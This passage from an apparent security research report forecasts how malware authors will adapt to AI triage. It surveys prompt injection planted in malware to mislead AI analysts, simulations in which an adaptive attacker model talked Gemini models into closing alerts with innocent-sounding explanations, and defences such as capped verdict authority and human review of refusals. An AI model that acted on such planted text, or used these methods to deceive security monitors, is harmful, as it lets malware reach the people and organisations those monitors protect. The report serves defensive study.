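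A 35% success rate could easily be worthwhile for an attacker. Suppose an AI model's verdict is final and it catches 60 of every 100 malicious files. If the best text works on 35% of the files the model would have caught, another 21 get through, raising the total from 40 to 61. Pasting in a comment takes a minute, so it would be low-effort upkeep under the work-averse model of attackers.

Defenders can also use the same text to detect the attack. If a third of the targets searched for text aimed at AI and blocked every file that contained it, the 61 files would fall to about 41, and the attacker would have gained almost nothing by adding the text. With a model that normally catches 95 of 100 files, the text raises the number that get through from 5 to about 38, and roughly 87% of targets would have to run the search to cancel the benefit. Attackers therefore have most to gain from prompt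 injection where AI triage works well and few defenders look for the text.

### Is the text always detectable?

Fetterman argues that a message to a language model must always be plain text and is therefore always detectable. An attacker can encrypt malicious code because the computer will decrypt it before running it, but encrypting a message to a model would normally stop the model from reading it too. The defender can search anything the model receives.

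Defenders can check exactly what the model will read, just before the model reads it. Antivirus scanners lacked this advantage because they had to expose an encrypted virus before they could search it. If an attacker hides text well enough to defeat the check, the text may no longer influence the model either.

A defender could read the text, but a search program would still have to identify it as hostile. Antivirus companies could read every byte of Washburn's decryption routines, but the routines varied too much for a fixed signature, and ordinary language is even easier to vary. A fixed search would catch all ten scripts that contain FRUITSHELL's comment, but the next author could reword the comment without building anything like a mutation engine.

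A broader search would catch more rewordings but also more harmless files, such as the instructions programmers now write for AI coding assistants and the examples of prompt injection that security researchers publish. Because hostile text is rare, most alarms would probably be false, as with malware detectors in general. That might be acceptable if an alarm only sends the file for a closer look, but not if it blocks the file.

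AI agent skills are especially hard to review because they consist largely of instructions to a model. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills. Benign and malicious skills both contain instructions, so a reviewer has to judge what those instructions would make the agent do. An attacker may also want the user's agent to follow an instruction that the reviewer overlooks, which is a different problem from misleading the reviewer. On ClawHub, a clean verdict is enough for approval, so a malicious skill that the reviewing model mistakenly cleared would be approved.

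Whether "always" is accurate also depends on where the defender looks. Some AI agents unpack a file, run it or follow links, and may then read text that was not readable in the original file. A search of the original file would miss that text, but a search of everything the agent reads might find it. Talos's claim is therefore sound if it means that defenders have access to the text when they check every input the model receives, but too strong if it predicts that they will find nearly all of it. The 84 samples cannot show how much defenders would miss, because Talos found them by searching for readable text, and the total excludes any samples its search failed to recognise.

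### How much of it reaches real computers

Talos counted 84 samples in 19 months, or between four and five a month, which suggests that prompt injection is still rare in malware. About 40% of the malware from 2020 that Maffia and colleagues tested used older evasion techniques. The two studies collected their samples differently, so the ratio between their figures means little, but Talos would have to be missing an enormous number of files for prompt injection to be anywhere near as common as the older techniques.

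A file in a public collection may never have been used against anyone. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined this for AI-related malware in general in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). It collected 405 samples and checked whether they had appeared on computers running the company's security software. Only 12 (3%) had. Most of the others were demonstrations of a technique, tests by security teams, or ordinary malware that used an AI company's name. Some of the demonstration ransomware asked for payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could recover the money.

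Unit 42 counted any malware that involved AI in its operation, delivery or branding, even programs that only had "ChatGPT" in their filenames, so its figures do not measure attempts against AI analysis. The 12 samples found on protected computers were eight versions of the FunkSec ransomware (the study's text says seven, but its list contains eight, which the total requires), a fake recipe application, two kinds of malware delivered through disguised installers or AI-assisted attacks, and a file spread alongside AI-branded lures. Unit 42 does not describe any of them as carrying text aimed at an AI analyst.

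A more serious problem is that the endpoint data run from December 2024 to June 2025, although the study came out in August 2026. The data end in the month when Check Point reported Skynet and a year before Hades and Gaslight, so they could not have included anything that first appeared later. If half of the 405 samples were newer than June 2025, for example, the share of the remaining samples that appeared in the endpoint data would be about 6% instead of 3%.

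Unit 42 also searched for exact copies of files, which would undercount malware whose makers produce a new version for each victim, as those of Vundo and Harakit did in the 2000s. A count of distinct samples is also a poor measure of how many people encountered them. The fake recipe application was one of the 12, but it turned up at more than 50 organisations. The study still supports the more modest conclusion that public collections contain many AI-related samples that probably never threatened anyone. That is a reason to be cautious about the 84 Talos samples too.

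Casework gives a different view because it starts with attacks on customers rather than with files. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed cases from its managed detection service, in which Sophos staff watch customers' systems and respond to attacks. Between July 2025 and June 2026, staff tagged 86 cases as involving AI. Of these, 34 were hostile activity that did involve AI, 25 were harmless AI programming tools that had set off alarms, and 27 only contained an AI-related keyword. The reviewers added four cases they knew of from other investigations to the 34 hostile ones, for a total of 38.

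In 30 of the 38, criminals had impersonated AI software, most often Claude, to get people to install malware. Sophos mentions no malware from that year of casework with text aimed at an AI analyst. This evidence is more recent than Unit 42's and suggests that the technique was not yet common in attacks on these customers.

This count of zero is weaker evidence than it would normally be. Sophos sorted the cases into attacks that use AI and attacks that exploit AI products or brands, and it describes no category for attempts to mislead AI analysis. An investigator who stopped an ordinary password stealer might have had no reason to read its comments, or to tag the case as AI-related after reading them. The 38 cases also cannot serve as the denominator for a rate, which would require the total number of malware cases and a search of all of them for text meant to mislead AI analysis.

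Given the reports from Talos, Unit 42 and Sophos, prompt injection had probably not become a routine feature of malware by the summer of 2026. There is stronger evidence that attackers have used it in real operations. Google had listed FRUITSHELL as operational by November 2025, and UAC-0099 used its script against an actual target.

### Reporting bias

Security companies have good reason to publicise anything new, which makes rare techniques look common. A password stealer with an odd comment can get a name, a blog post and press coverage, while thousands without one go unnoticed. Recorded Future counted four announcements of "first-ever" AI malware or AI attacks between July and November 2025, many of which other researchers soon disputed or found underwhelming. One of them, the ransomware PromptLock, turned out to be a demonstration for an academic paper. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence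 itself, but here it is criticising its own industry.

Secondary reports also tend to overstate the original findings. Socket had said only that the text in Hades could cause trouble in weak pipelines, but the headline of Ferreira (2026), *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, presented as fact that scanners were skipping the malicious code. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes Gaslight as causing models to misinterpret or abandon their analysis, which SentinelLABS had reported only as the malware's aim. A count of successful attacks based on headlines or incident databases would include at least two that the original research does not support.

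This is partly because intentions are much easier to establish than effects. An analyst can infer from a comment what its writer hoped it would do, but showing that it worked requires a record of the model's input, its output and what happened to the file afterwards. Ideally the analyst would also have the model analyze the same file without the comment, since a model can misjudge malware for other reasons. The notes for *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, a Beers with Talos podcast episode with Fetterman, make a similar point about AI in malware generally, that finding it is easier than establishing whether it works.

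Successful attempts bias the record in the other direction. If the text persuades a model to close an alert, the organisation may never look at the file again, let alone send it to a researcher. Most known cases were discovered because someone examined the file by another route, such as VirusTotal or an update to Apple's built-in malware protection. Malware made for a single target may never reach a public collection. State-backed groups may also be keeping better methods secret, so the crude text in UAC-0099's script is weak evidence about what the most capable groups can do.

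Some successes would probably still be discovered, however. If malware that gets past triage steals data or encrypts files, investigators may later recover it and read the prompt injection it contains. Attacks that nobody noticed would stay hidden longest, but they are missing from every count of malware, not only from counts of prompt injection. A large number of hidden successes is therefore less likely where the damage is obvious, as with ransomware, than in espionage.

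A company that sells AI triage benefits from reporting that attackers take AI seriously and that its own system resisted them, as Check Point did. It has much less reason to publish a case in which its product dismissed a real attack as harmless. The lack of documented successful attacks is therefore weaker evidence that they don't happen than it would be if customers or independent investigators had access to the records.

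The companies that run AI triage could answer much of this from data they already hold. They could search the files behind alerts that their models closed for text aimed at an AI, and have people re-examine the files that contain it. Rerunning the model on those files with the text removed would show how many verdicts the text had changed. Even a result of zero would be informative if the company also published how many files it had searched.

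## The estimate: how fast attackers will adapt, and in what forms

Attackers have so far adapted to AI triage at about the pace the antivirus record would suggest. Text meant to mislead or stop a model appeared after 21 months. Other attackers copied it, and it has since appeared in real campaigns, but it is not yet a routine feature of malware. It will probably stay uncommon in mass malware through 2027, and it has perhaps a 30% chance of becoming routine there by the end of 2029. All the probabilities in this section are this report's own estimates, based on a handful of past cases and several judgement calls. The arithmetic is included so that readers can substitute their own judgements.

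### The timeline beside earlier defences

The count starts on 24 April 2023, when VirusTotal launched Code Insight.

| Stage | AI triage | Time since April 2023 | Earlier defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known attempt | FRUITSHELL, January 2025 | About 21 months | 1 to 7 years, median 1.5 |
| Reuse by others | At least four actors, by about April 2026 | At most 36 months | 2 to 3 years (Mutation Engine) |
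| Use in real operations | Hades campaign, June 2026 | About 38 months | 2 years (Tequila) to 7 years (RobbinHood) |
| Routine use | Not reached by December 2026 | More than 43 months | 3 to 12 years, or never |

The median of 1.5 years comes from eight defences with a dated first attempt: the seven in the case histories and Google's Safe Browsing. The first attempt against AI triage took three months longer than the median, even though typing a comment is far easier than writing a mutation engine. This is most likely because attackers had little to gain at first. In May 2023, VirusTotal (2023) described Code Insight as a way to augment human analysts, not replace them.

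The date of the third stage is debatable. Google had already marked FRUITSHELL as observed in operations in November 2025, after about 30 months, but its users may not have cared about the comment. The evidence from mid-2026 is firmer. Ferreira reported on Hades on 12 June, and *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) covered Gaslight on 24 June. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) described the UAC-0099 attack in Ukraine on 31 August, so ESET's finding dates from August rather than September. With three separate cases in under three months, the third stage is unlikely to be one person's experiment.

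### A starting estimate for routine use

Six earlier cases have enough history to show whether an evasion became routine:

- Cloaking against Safe Browsing took three or four years.
- Shared polymorphic engines took about six.
- Mass-produced variants took nine or less.
- EDR killers took about twelve, and then only among ransomware gangs.
- Metamorphic viruses never became routine.
- The Cylance bypass has no known criminal use.

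AI triage was 3.6 years old in early December 2026. Cloaking had become routine by about that age, so it isn't evidence about what happens to an evasion that is still rare after 3.6 years. None of the other five cases became routine between 3.6 and 4.7 years, the age AI triage will reach at the end of 2027. One of them, the shared engines, became routine by 6.7 years, the age AI triage will reach at the end of 2029.

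Taken literally, these counts give 0% and 20%, but nobody should forecast 0% from five cases. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance for the next case as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

where k of n past cases reached the stage in time. This gives 1/7, or 14%, by the end of 2027 and 2/7, or 29%, by the end of 2029.

Other start dates and other sets of cases give different answers:

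| Start date and cases | By end of 2027 | By end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023, all six cases | 14% | 29% |
| April 2024, when Security Copilot went on general sale | 25% | 25% |
| February 2026, when ClawHub began approving skills on a model's verdict | 13% | 25% |
| April 2023, if mass-produced variants were already routine by 2005 | 14% | 43% |
| April 2023, only evasions that did become routine | 20% | 40% |
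| April 2023, only shared engines and mass-produced variants, which were cheap to copy | 25% | 50% |

The start date affects the estimate less than the choice of cases does. A later start makes AI triage a younger defence, which leaves less time for an evasion to spread, but it also brings the fast cloaking case back into the comparison. The second row shows the same figure twice because, with six cases, the estimate can only move in large steps. For anyone who thinks prompt injection belongs with the low-effort, easily copied evasions, the starting estimate for 2029 would be 50% instead of 29%, although two cases are very weak evidence for any number.

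A later start would also place the first attempts before the defence. VirusTotal's *Integrating Code Insight into Reverse Engineering Workflows* (2025) announced in August that analysts could send the service code recovered from compiled programs. Skynet, a compiled program containing text aimed at a model, had reached VirusTotal two months earlier. If the start is February 2026, the first attempt came 13 months before the defence. Attackers evidently respond to what they expect defenders to use, as they did when Microsoft announced the macro block in advance. April 2023 is therefore the better start for first attempts, and a later date is probably better for anything that depends on profit.

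### Adjusting for what is different now

Attackers can now use AI themselves, which should speed them up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, one AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. The report also describes experimental malware that requests new code from an AI service while running, to evade antivirus software. A weakness of this design is that the provider can suspend the attacker's account. Faster development also does not necessarily make malware more successful. Kovacs (2026) draws this distinction in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, based on Unit 42's 405 samples.

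The price of this help is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold annual fall, and cites another study that found a rate of about 24-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3-fold on another. If a criminal group would pay $10,000 in model fees today to test and rework its malware, the same work a year later would cost about $770 at the 13-fold rate, or $1,000–2,000 at the 5- to 10-fold rate. The price falls more slowly the longer a level of performance has been available. Roodman and Bye found a 75-fold annual rate when models first reach a level, but under 5-fold two years later.

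In the work-averse model, a tenfold cut in the cost of a new attack shortened the wait for it by a factor of 4 to 14. Applying that factor here every year would be a mistake, because model fees are only part of an attacker's costs. Cheaper AI should help attackers more with testing drafts and rewriting programs than with prompt injection, where pasting in a comment was already almost free. Defenders also gain from cheaper AI. If prices fall 13-fold a year, defenders will be able to analyse a file three times in about five months' time for what one analysis costs now.

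Many defenders also rely on the same few models, which makes a working evasion more valuable to attackers. They can do much of the search for one in private. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. A criminal who owns such a card doesn't need a service like Scan4You, so police have no server to seize. But an evasion that works on an open model may fail on the target's model, so private testing is less informative than it was for attackers who had a copy of the actual scanner.

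Faster updates, however, favor defenders. A virus writer in 1992 could count on people running scanners that were months old, but the operator of a hosted model can change its instructions, or add a search for hostile text, for every customer in a day. This probably won't delay attempts, but it should reduce how long any one wording works and make the technique less worth selling.

Uneven deployment also slows routine use, perhaps more than anything else. Mass criminals want methods that work against most of their targets, and most targets do not have an AI model deciding what gets through. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. On the scale British government analysts use, that means about 5% at most.

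### Probabilities for the end of 2027 and the end of 2029

A forecast is only useful if people can later agree on whether it came true, so each of the three events needs a definition.

Prompt injection counts as routine in mass malware if at least 5% of new malicious files contain text meant to mislead or stop an AI examiner. This threshold is low compared with the 40% of malware that used older evasion techniques in 2020, but it fits the historical cases reasonably well. In 1996, when virus authors commonly shared polymorphic engines, about 5% of known viruses were polymorphic.

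A breach counts as decisive if a public account from the victim, an investigator or a court shows that an AI system cleared, closed or failed to examine a malicious item because of something the attacker put there, that nothing else stopped the item, and that real harm followed. Researchers' demonstrations don't count. Neither do prompt injections that hijack an ordinary AI assistant, since the assistant was not judging anything for a security team.

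The third event, sale as a standard feature, happens when at least three unconnected sellers of malware, or of services that disguise it, routinely include evasion of AI analysis in what they sell.

| Event | By end of 2027 | By end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine in mass malware | 10% (3–25%) | 30% (10–55%) |
| Documented breach in which a misled AI verdict was decisive | 20% (10–35%) | 45% (25–65%) |
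| Sold as a standard criminal feature | 45% (25–65%) | 75% (50–90%) |

The ranges in brackets show how far each figure could move under other defensible assumptions.

For routine use, the 2027 figure is lower than the 14% starting estimate because the number of samples would have to grow so much. Fetterman found only four or five a month. Symantec was finding at least 20,000 new threats a day around 2009, and 5% of that would be about 30,000 files a month. Growing from four or five to 30,000 takes nearly 13 doublings, which would require one doubling a month until the end of 2027 or one every three months until the end of 2029. If Talos found only 1% of the files that exist, it would take six doublings, or one every two months until the end of 2027.

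Growth may not be smooth, though. Criminals generate most variants automatically, so if the people behind one large malware family put such text in every copy, the count could pass the threshold within weeks. This possibility accounts for most of the 10%. By 2029, it will have had more time to happen and more targets will have AI triage, so the estimate stays close to the historical 29%.

The estimated chance of a publicly proven decisive breach by the end of 2027 is 20%, the product of two estimates. The chance that such a breach happens is probably around 80%, because many organisations are adopting these tools and many attackers need only one success. If one happens, a 25% chance that anyone proves it in public seems generous enough, since companies have little reason to publish such a failure. For the end of 2029, the same two estimates are 90% and 50%, which give 45%.

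Experience with prompt injection in general is a reason not to raise the estimate. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, still puts it first among threats to applications built on language models. Yet few incidents have been recorded, even though this field is much larger than attacks on AI security monitoring.

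Sale as a feature is the most likely of the three because it requires the least of sellers, who can add some text to a product for free and advertise protection from AI analysis whether or not it works. Criminal developers have bundled such extras before. Citadel came with access to Scan4You, and RansomHub gave its partners an EDR killer. The main doubt about 2027 is whether AI triage will have caught enough of buyers' malware for them to ask for protection from it.

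### Which forms the response will take

Misleading the examiner is one of five forms of attacker response, and prompt injection is only one way to do it. The other four forms are mostly older and probably more important.

Changing a file's appearance takes almost no effort, because criminals have automated it for two decades. There is about a 95% chance that it will still be the most common form of adaptation at the end of 2029. It should work less well against a model that judges what code does than against a signature, but attackers will keep doing it as long as their targets also run ordinary scanners. NCSC considers it almost certain that skilled attackers will keep experimenting with automated, rapid changes to malware and to the servers behind it. AI could also make deeper changes easier, such as those in metamorphic viruses, which stayed rare largely because they were so hard to write.

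Misleading the examiner with text takes about as little effort. The number of known samples will very likely grow, but individual approaches may not last. For example, a security team can make refusals useless to attackers with one rule that sends unfinished analyses to a person. There is perhaps a 65% chance that attempts to provoke a refusal will be a minority of newly reported cases by the end of 2029. Disabling the examiner is harder, since it takes a flawed driver or something similar, but ransomware gangs already pay for tools that do this to EDR. When the model is hosted elsewhere and out of their reach, they can still attack the software on the victim's computer that sends it data.

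Testing before release takes moderate effort, which is falling faster than the effort for other forms of adaptation, for the reasons Roodman and Bye measured. There is about a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 investigators will publish evidence of a criminal group testing malware against a language model used as an examiner, and about an 85% chance that they will by the end of 2029. The laboratory that Sophos found came close, but its agents were testing against EDR products, not a language model. Testing is easy to underestimate because, when it works, the only trace is malware that gets past the detector.

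Withholding behaviour takes more effort for each program, and attackers have reason to do it only against a sandbox. AI triage could weaken or strengthen that reason, depending on what the model reads. A model that reads the code may detect the checks for a sandbox, while one that reads only the sandbox's record will have no activity to analyse. The share of malware using published techniques, about 40% in 2020, will most likely be between a third and 60% in 2029. Nothing in the long-run measurements suggests a sudden jump.

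Moving to a channel nobody examines can be the hardest change for attackers, since they may have to find a new way to reach people. It is also the change most likely to last. After the macro block, criminals eventually settled on stealing passwords and on deceptions such as ClickFix, which may leave no malicious file to analyse. If AI triage becomes good at judging files and packages, there is about an 80% chance that by 2029 large security companies will report a further shift towards attacks that involve neither. It will be hard to tell how much of that shift AI triage caused.

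### Would this method have worked before?

A forecaster using the same method in January 1992, when Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, would have had two finished rounds to learn from. Cascade and Washburn's 1260 each appeared about a year after the defence it evaded. In both rounds, a virus using the new technique reached large numbers of people within about two years. After two such results in two rounds, Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance of the same result in the third. The forecaster would therefore have expected viruses built with the Mutation Engine to spread widely too, but only a dozen or two appeared.

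The forecast would have looked better for polymorphic viruses as a whole, which were still a real problem in 1996. It would also have been right that someone would try to resist generic decryption within a year or so of its spread. Generic decryption spread in about 1995, and the first attempt to resist it came by 1996.

By 2007 the record held five first attempts to evade a new defence, all made within two years of its introduction. Google had launched Safe Browsing by mid-2006, so the method would have predicted an attempt to evade it by mid-2008, and Google discovered cloaking in 2008. Evasion had come into wide use within three years in two earlier cases (Cascade and Tequila) but not in two others (the Mutation Engine's viruses and metamorphic viruses), so the method would have put the chance of wide use within three years at 50%. Cloaking was in wide use by August 2009. The method would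 not have predicted that the median malware domain would soon last two hours. Attackers had always changed whatever was easy to change, but the older record had no data on how often they changed domains.

The method would have failed in the mid-2010s. All six earlier first attempts had come within two years, so it would have given an 88% chance that first attempts on machine-learning products and EDR would too. The first known attempts took about five years for one and up to seven for the other, probably because few attackers or victims had these products at first. The method would have done better in April 2023. The median of the eight lags would have put the first attempt on AI triage in October 2024, and FRUITSHELL appeared three months after that date.

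These backtests somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the cases were chosen in hindsight. They still suggest that the method is fairly good at predicting when a first attempt will come if attackers have easy access to the defence, but little better than chance at predicting how far an evasion will spread. The first attempts against AI triage have already happened, and the method is less reliable for the later stages, which is the main reason their ranges are wide.

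### Is antivirus the right comparison?

One could object that the antivirus record is the wrong reference class. A scanner compares patterns, whereas a language model reads ordinary language and may act on it, so evading the model takes no programming skill. On this view, the contest between spammers and spam filters would be a better comparison, because spammers also reworded their messages until the filters let them through.

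The spam record suggests faster adaptation and quicker turnover of techniques. Spammers seem to have adjusted to each version of SpamAssassin within about a year, and around half of their techniques died out. If AI triage followed that pattern, text aimed at models might have a 25% chance of becoming routine by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2029, though any particular wording would soon disappear. Giving the spam record one-third of the weight and the table's estimates two-thirds would yield 15% and 37% for the same dates.

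The spam record should not get more weight yet, because by the time of those measurements filters stood between spammers and a large share of their audience, and spammers could easily test messages on them. AI triage stands between attackers and a smaller share of their targets, and attackers can't test against it as easily. The two reference classes therefore give different estimates mostly because of adoption. If models come to examine nearly everything that reaches ordinary users, the spam record will become the better guide, and the estimate for 2029 should rise towards 50%.

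The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) offers another comparison, with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when organisations connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. Better development practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance came only after major incidents. This comparison provides no adaptation lags, so we can't use it to estimate a date. It suggests that organisations will give models authority first and test them against hostile input later, which would raise the chance of a decisive breach by 2029 to perhaps 60%. The report also notes that AI capabilities are spreading faster than internet technology did, and that the United States depends far more on computers than it did 25 years ago. Both differences make a slow correction more damaging.

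### How other forecasts compare

No published forecast seems to give probabilities for these three events, but several cover related ground. In the most precise of them, the NCSC judges it "highly likely", or about 80–90% on the British scale, that skilled attackers will be using AI-enabled automation to help them evade detection by 2027. It gives the same rating to skilled criminals concentrating on selling AI-enabled tools as a service. Those ratings are consistent with a 45% chance that evasion of AI analysis becomes a standard feature by then, because a market for AI-assisted attack tools could exist for some time before its customers worried about AI analysis.

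NCSC also expected AI to improve existing methods more than it created new ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached a similar conclusion about what had happened so far. Both are consistent with giving older forms of evasion more weight than prompt injection. NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before the end of its forecast period, but this judgement may be less reliable because models have improved a great deal since it was made in May 2025.

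Forecasts like these can be hard to score. In January 2024 NCSC said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In February 2026, just after that period ended, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI was contributing to faster and larger attacks but that its effect on their number was unknown, partly because better detection can also raise the count. NCSC may well have been right, but nobody can show it from the available figures. The 5% threshold for routine use could be similarly hard to score if no company publishes a suitable count.

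Forecasters disagree more about who will benefit overall. The National Academies expect attackers to gain in the near term and think defenders could gain later, with enough investment. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, judged that AI had on balance helped defenders so far, but warned that this might not last. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that defenders could gain more than attackers if they keep up with new tactics and use their ability to impose delays. These views conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different periods and CSET's depends on demanding conditions.

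CNAS warns that the most capable models may become more expensive to run, which would favour attackers with money. This could happen even as any given level of ability gets cheaper each year. Mass criminals would then use roughly last year's abilities at a low price, while state-backed groups could pay to use the newest ones against a few chosen targets. If so, the best evasions of AI triage will probably appear first in espionage, where victims notice and publish the least, and the public record will lag further behind attacks than it did for viruses.

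## Which defensive positions carry over to AI oversight tools

Prompt injection will probably stay uncommon in mass malware through 2027, so security teams still have time to decide how much should depend on a model's verdict. The antivirus record supports seven positions on that question, some more strongly than others.

| Position | Closest earlier case | Support for use with AI triage | Main cost |
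|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what a verdict can do by itself | Symantec's first reputation product warned people about rare programs but let them decide | Good, mostly from simulations | More alerts for people to read |
| Treat everything in a sample as evidence | Generic decryption ran suspect code only where it could do no damage | Partial: helps against orders, not against lies | Almost none |
| Send refusals and failed analyses to a person | Generic decryption passed a file when time ran out, which left room for slow-starting viruses | Good reasoning, no direct test | A queue that attackers can flood |
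| Combine signals that fail for different reasons | Safe Browsing's reputation system caught sites that three other methods missed | Strong | Extra alerts, dependence on accurate records |
| Restrict attackers' access to verdicts | The closure of Scan4You and AVCheck | Mixed | Less help for honest users |
| Update quickly | Labelling 1% of new apps each month gave Drebin almost half of the possible improvement | Strong for ordinary change, weaker for deliberate evasion | Constant work, and updates that break something |
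| Remove abilities | AutoRun and macro restrictions | Strong where people can do without the ability | Lost features |

### Limiting what a verdict can do

An attacker gains from a wrong verdict only if the verdict changes what happens next. Canale's fixed rules limit the damage even if the model fails completely. Applying the rule about high-risk alerts before calling the model cut calls by 19% without changing any decisions.

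Rules for closing or escalating alerts should not depend on the model's own confidence. Canale trained several small models for the same job, and they all stated 90% confidence with every answer, so a rule that required 90% confidence before closing an alert never kept one open. The rule that sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts still worked, because the risk score came from another part of the system.

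Limits also matter when a verdict triggers a response, such as disconnecting a laptop. In Canale's simulation, automatic responses contained 17 attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes and left people 6 cases a day to review. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, but the median rose to 28.7 minutes and the workload to 76 reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic responses each day hit harmless activity. Canale recommends automatic action only where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage. An attacker who could provoke false alarms might use automatic responses to disrupt a company, much as the misleading fragments in Gotcha-E could lead a cleaning tool to ruin a file.

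### Treating the sample as evidence

Telling a model to treat everything in a file or log as evidence takes almost no effort and helps against crude prompt injection. Canale gave both Google models this instruction, then added text to the logs that told them what to conclude. Flash-lite closed one case because of the text, and Gemini 4 closed none.

Both models did worse against an attacker that could adapt. The attacker was another model, which wrote text for the fields a real attacker would control, received only the verdict, and tried again. Excluding attacks that flash-lite had already wrongly closed, the attacker got 22% past it on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded with 17% (about 4 of 24) on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that figure. Fixed rules reduced the final success rates to 30% against flash-lite and 8% against Gemini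 4.

The successful text offered innocent explanations for the activity instead of giving the model orders. A model can treat an explanation as evidence and still believe it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar shift in attacks on AI agents, the most effective of which increasingly resemble social engineering. It warns that filters for hostile inputs usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising a lie often requires information outside the text.

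A triage system can look for that information in records the attacker cannot edit. If a log entry contains a claim that someone had permission, for example, the system can check the company's own list of approvals. Outside records help even when the logs contain no false claims. When Canale removed the tables that linked people to their roles and devices, flash-lite's recall fell from 30% to 21%.

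### Refusals and failed analyses

Generic decryption left more simulations inconclusive than people could check. If a language model completes nearly all of its analyses, people can review the rest.

The extra work for analysts depends on how often the model fails. In the SANS Institute's example of 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each, a 1% failure rate would give analysts 45 alerts, or 7.5 hours of work. An attacker could add to that work by sending many files that make the model stop. Coker reports that OWASP recommends capping the requests any one source can make in a given period. But if triage counted files over the cap as clean, an attacker could flood the system and then send the real malware. Holding those files until someone has time to check them is safer, but it also delays legitimate users' files.

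An empty search result needs similar treatment, since a model can easily mistake it for evidence that nothing is wrong. In AIDA, the approach Tsegai and colleagues designed, the model making the final decision may dismiss an alert if the evidence positively explains the activity as harmless, or if the alert itself contains no sign of an attack. Failing to find other suspicious events is not enough. This is an instruction, not a fixed rule, so the model may sometimes ignore it.

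No public test seems to measure how many attacks a team catches by sending failed analyses to people. The best argument for sending them is that attackers in the three known cases from 2026 mostly tried to make the model stop.

### Combining signals that fail for different reasons

Three of Safe Browsing's methods failed together because they all examined the same download. Separate records can prevent this. In Canale's simulation, the adaptive attacker got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert in two of seven attacks, but both attacks still reached analysts through other alerts that the attacker could not influence.

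Those other alerts existed because Canale's best detectors also raised the risk scores of connected people and devices. This helped most with attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems. When Canale removed the connections and kept everything else the same, recall on those attacks fell from 81% to 62%, while recall on attacks confined to one layer fell only from 66% to 63%.

It also makes more work for analysts, who had to open 4.3 case files per detected attack, compared with 2.2 without the connections. The detectors also depended on accurate inventories. Without the list of who owned each device, one detector raised 64% more false positives. An inventory that every detector uses can cause them all to fail together, so a company has to protect it as carefully as the detectors.

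### Restricting verdicts and updating quickly

Criminals paid for test oracles because a second attempt is more useful when they know how the first one went. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections against Anthropic's Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Limiting an attacker to one attempt would cut the success rate to about a thirteenth of the rate for 100 attempts. Canale's results are less consistent. Retries more than doubled the success rate against flash-lite but had no effect against Gemini 4.

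A company can keep its own verdicts private more easily than a public service can. VirusTotal is useful largely because it publishes verdicts, and honest programmers need to know when a scanner has flagged their software. Even when verdicts are private, attackers can often infer them from whether their malware got through. Restricting access should slow attackers who need feedback from the target's own system, but it will do little about private testing.

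Repeated attempts on the target's system can also give the attacker away. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so a log of failed actions may reveal it early.

For quick updates, OpenAI has a method that antivirus companies lacked in the 1990s. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that the company trained to attack the AI agent in its web browser:

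1. The attacking model writes a prompt injection and tries it on the agent in a simulator.
2. It receives the agent's actions and full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders, and revises the attack.
3. OpenAI trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked, and improves other safeguards where they also failed.

In December 2025 OpenAI used this process to find a new class of attack, and it sent a retrained agent to all users of the browser. By contrast, scanners could not reliably detect the Tequila virus until months after it began to spread. But OpenAI's post gives no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

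Updates can also make a defence worse, as reinforcement learning did to Canale's small model. Canale's remedy is to run simulated attacks every night and compare the results with earlier ones. These tests will catch a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar attacks only if they include attack types left out of training.

### Removing abilities

Taking away powers that an AI tool doesn't need is the equivalent of restricting AutoRun, because it limits what the model can do when it is mistaken. Coker reports that OWASP advises giving agents as few tools and permissions as possible. "Excessive agency", meaning that a model has more power or independence than its job requires, rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 ranking of risks.

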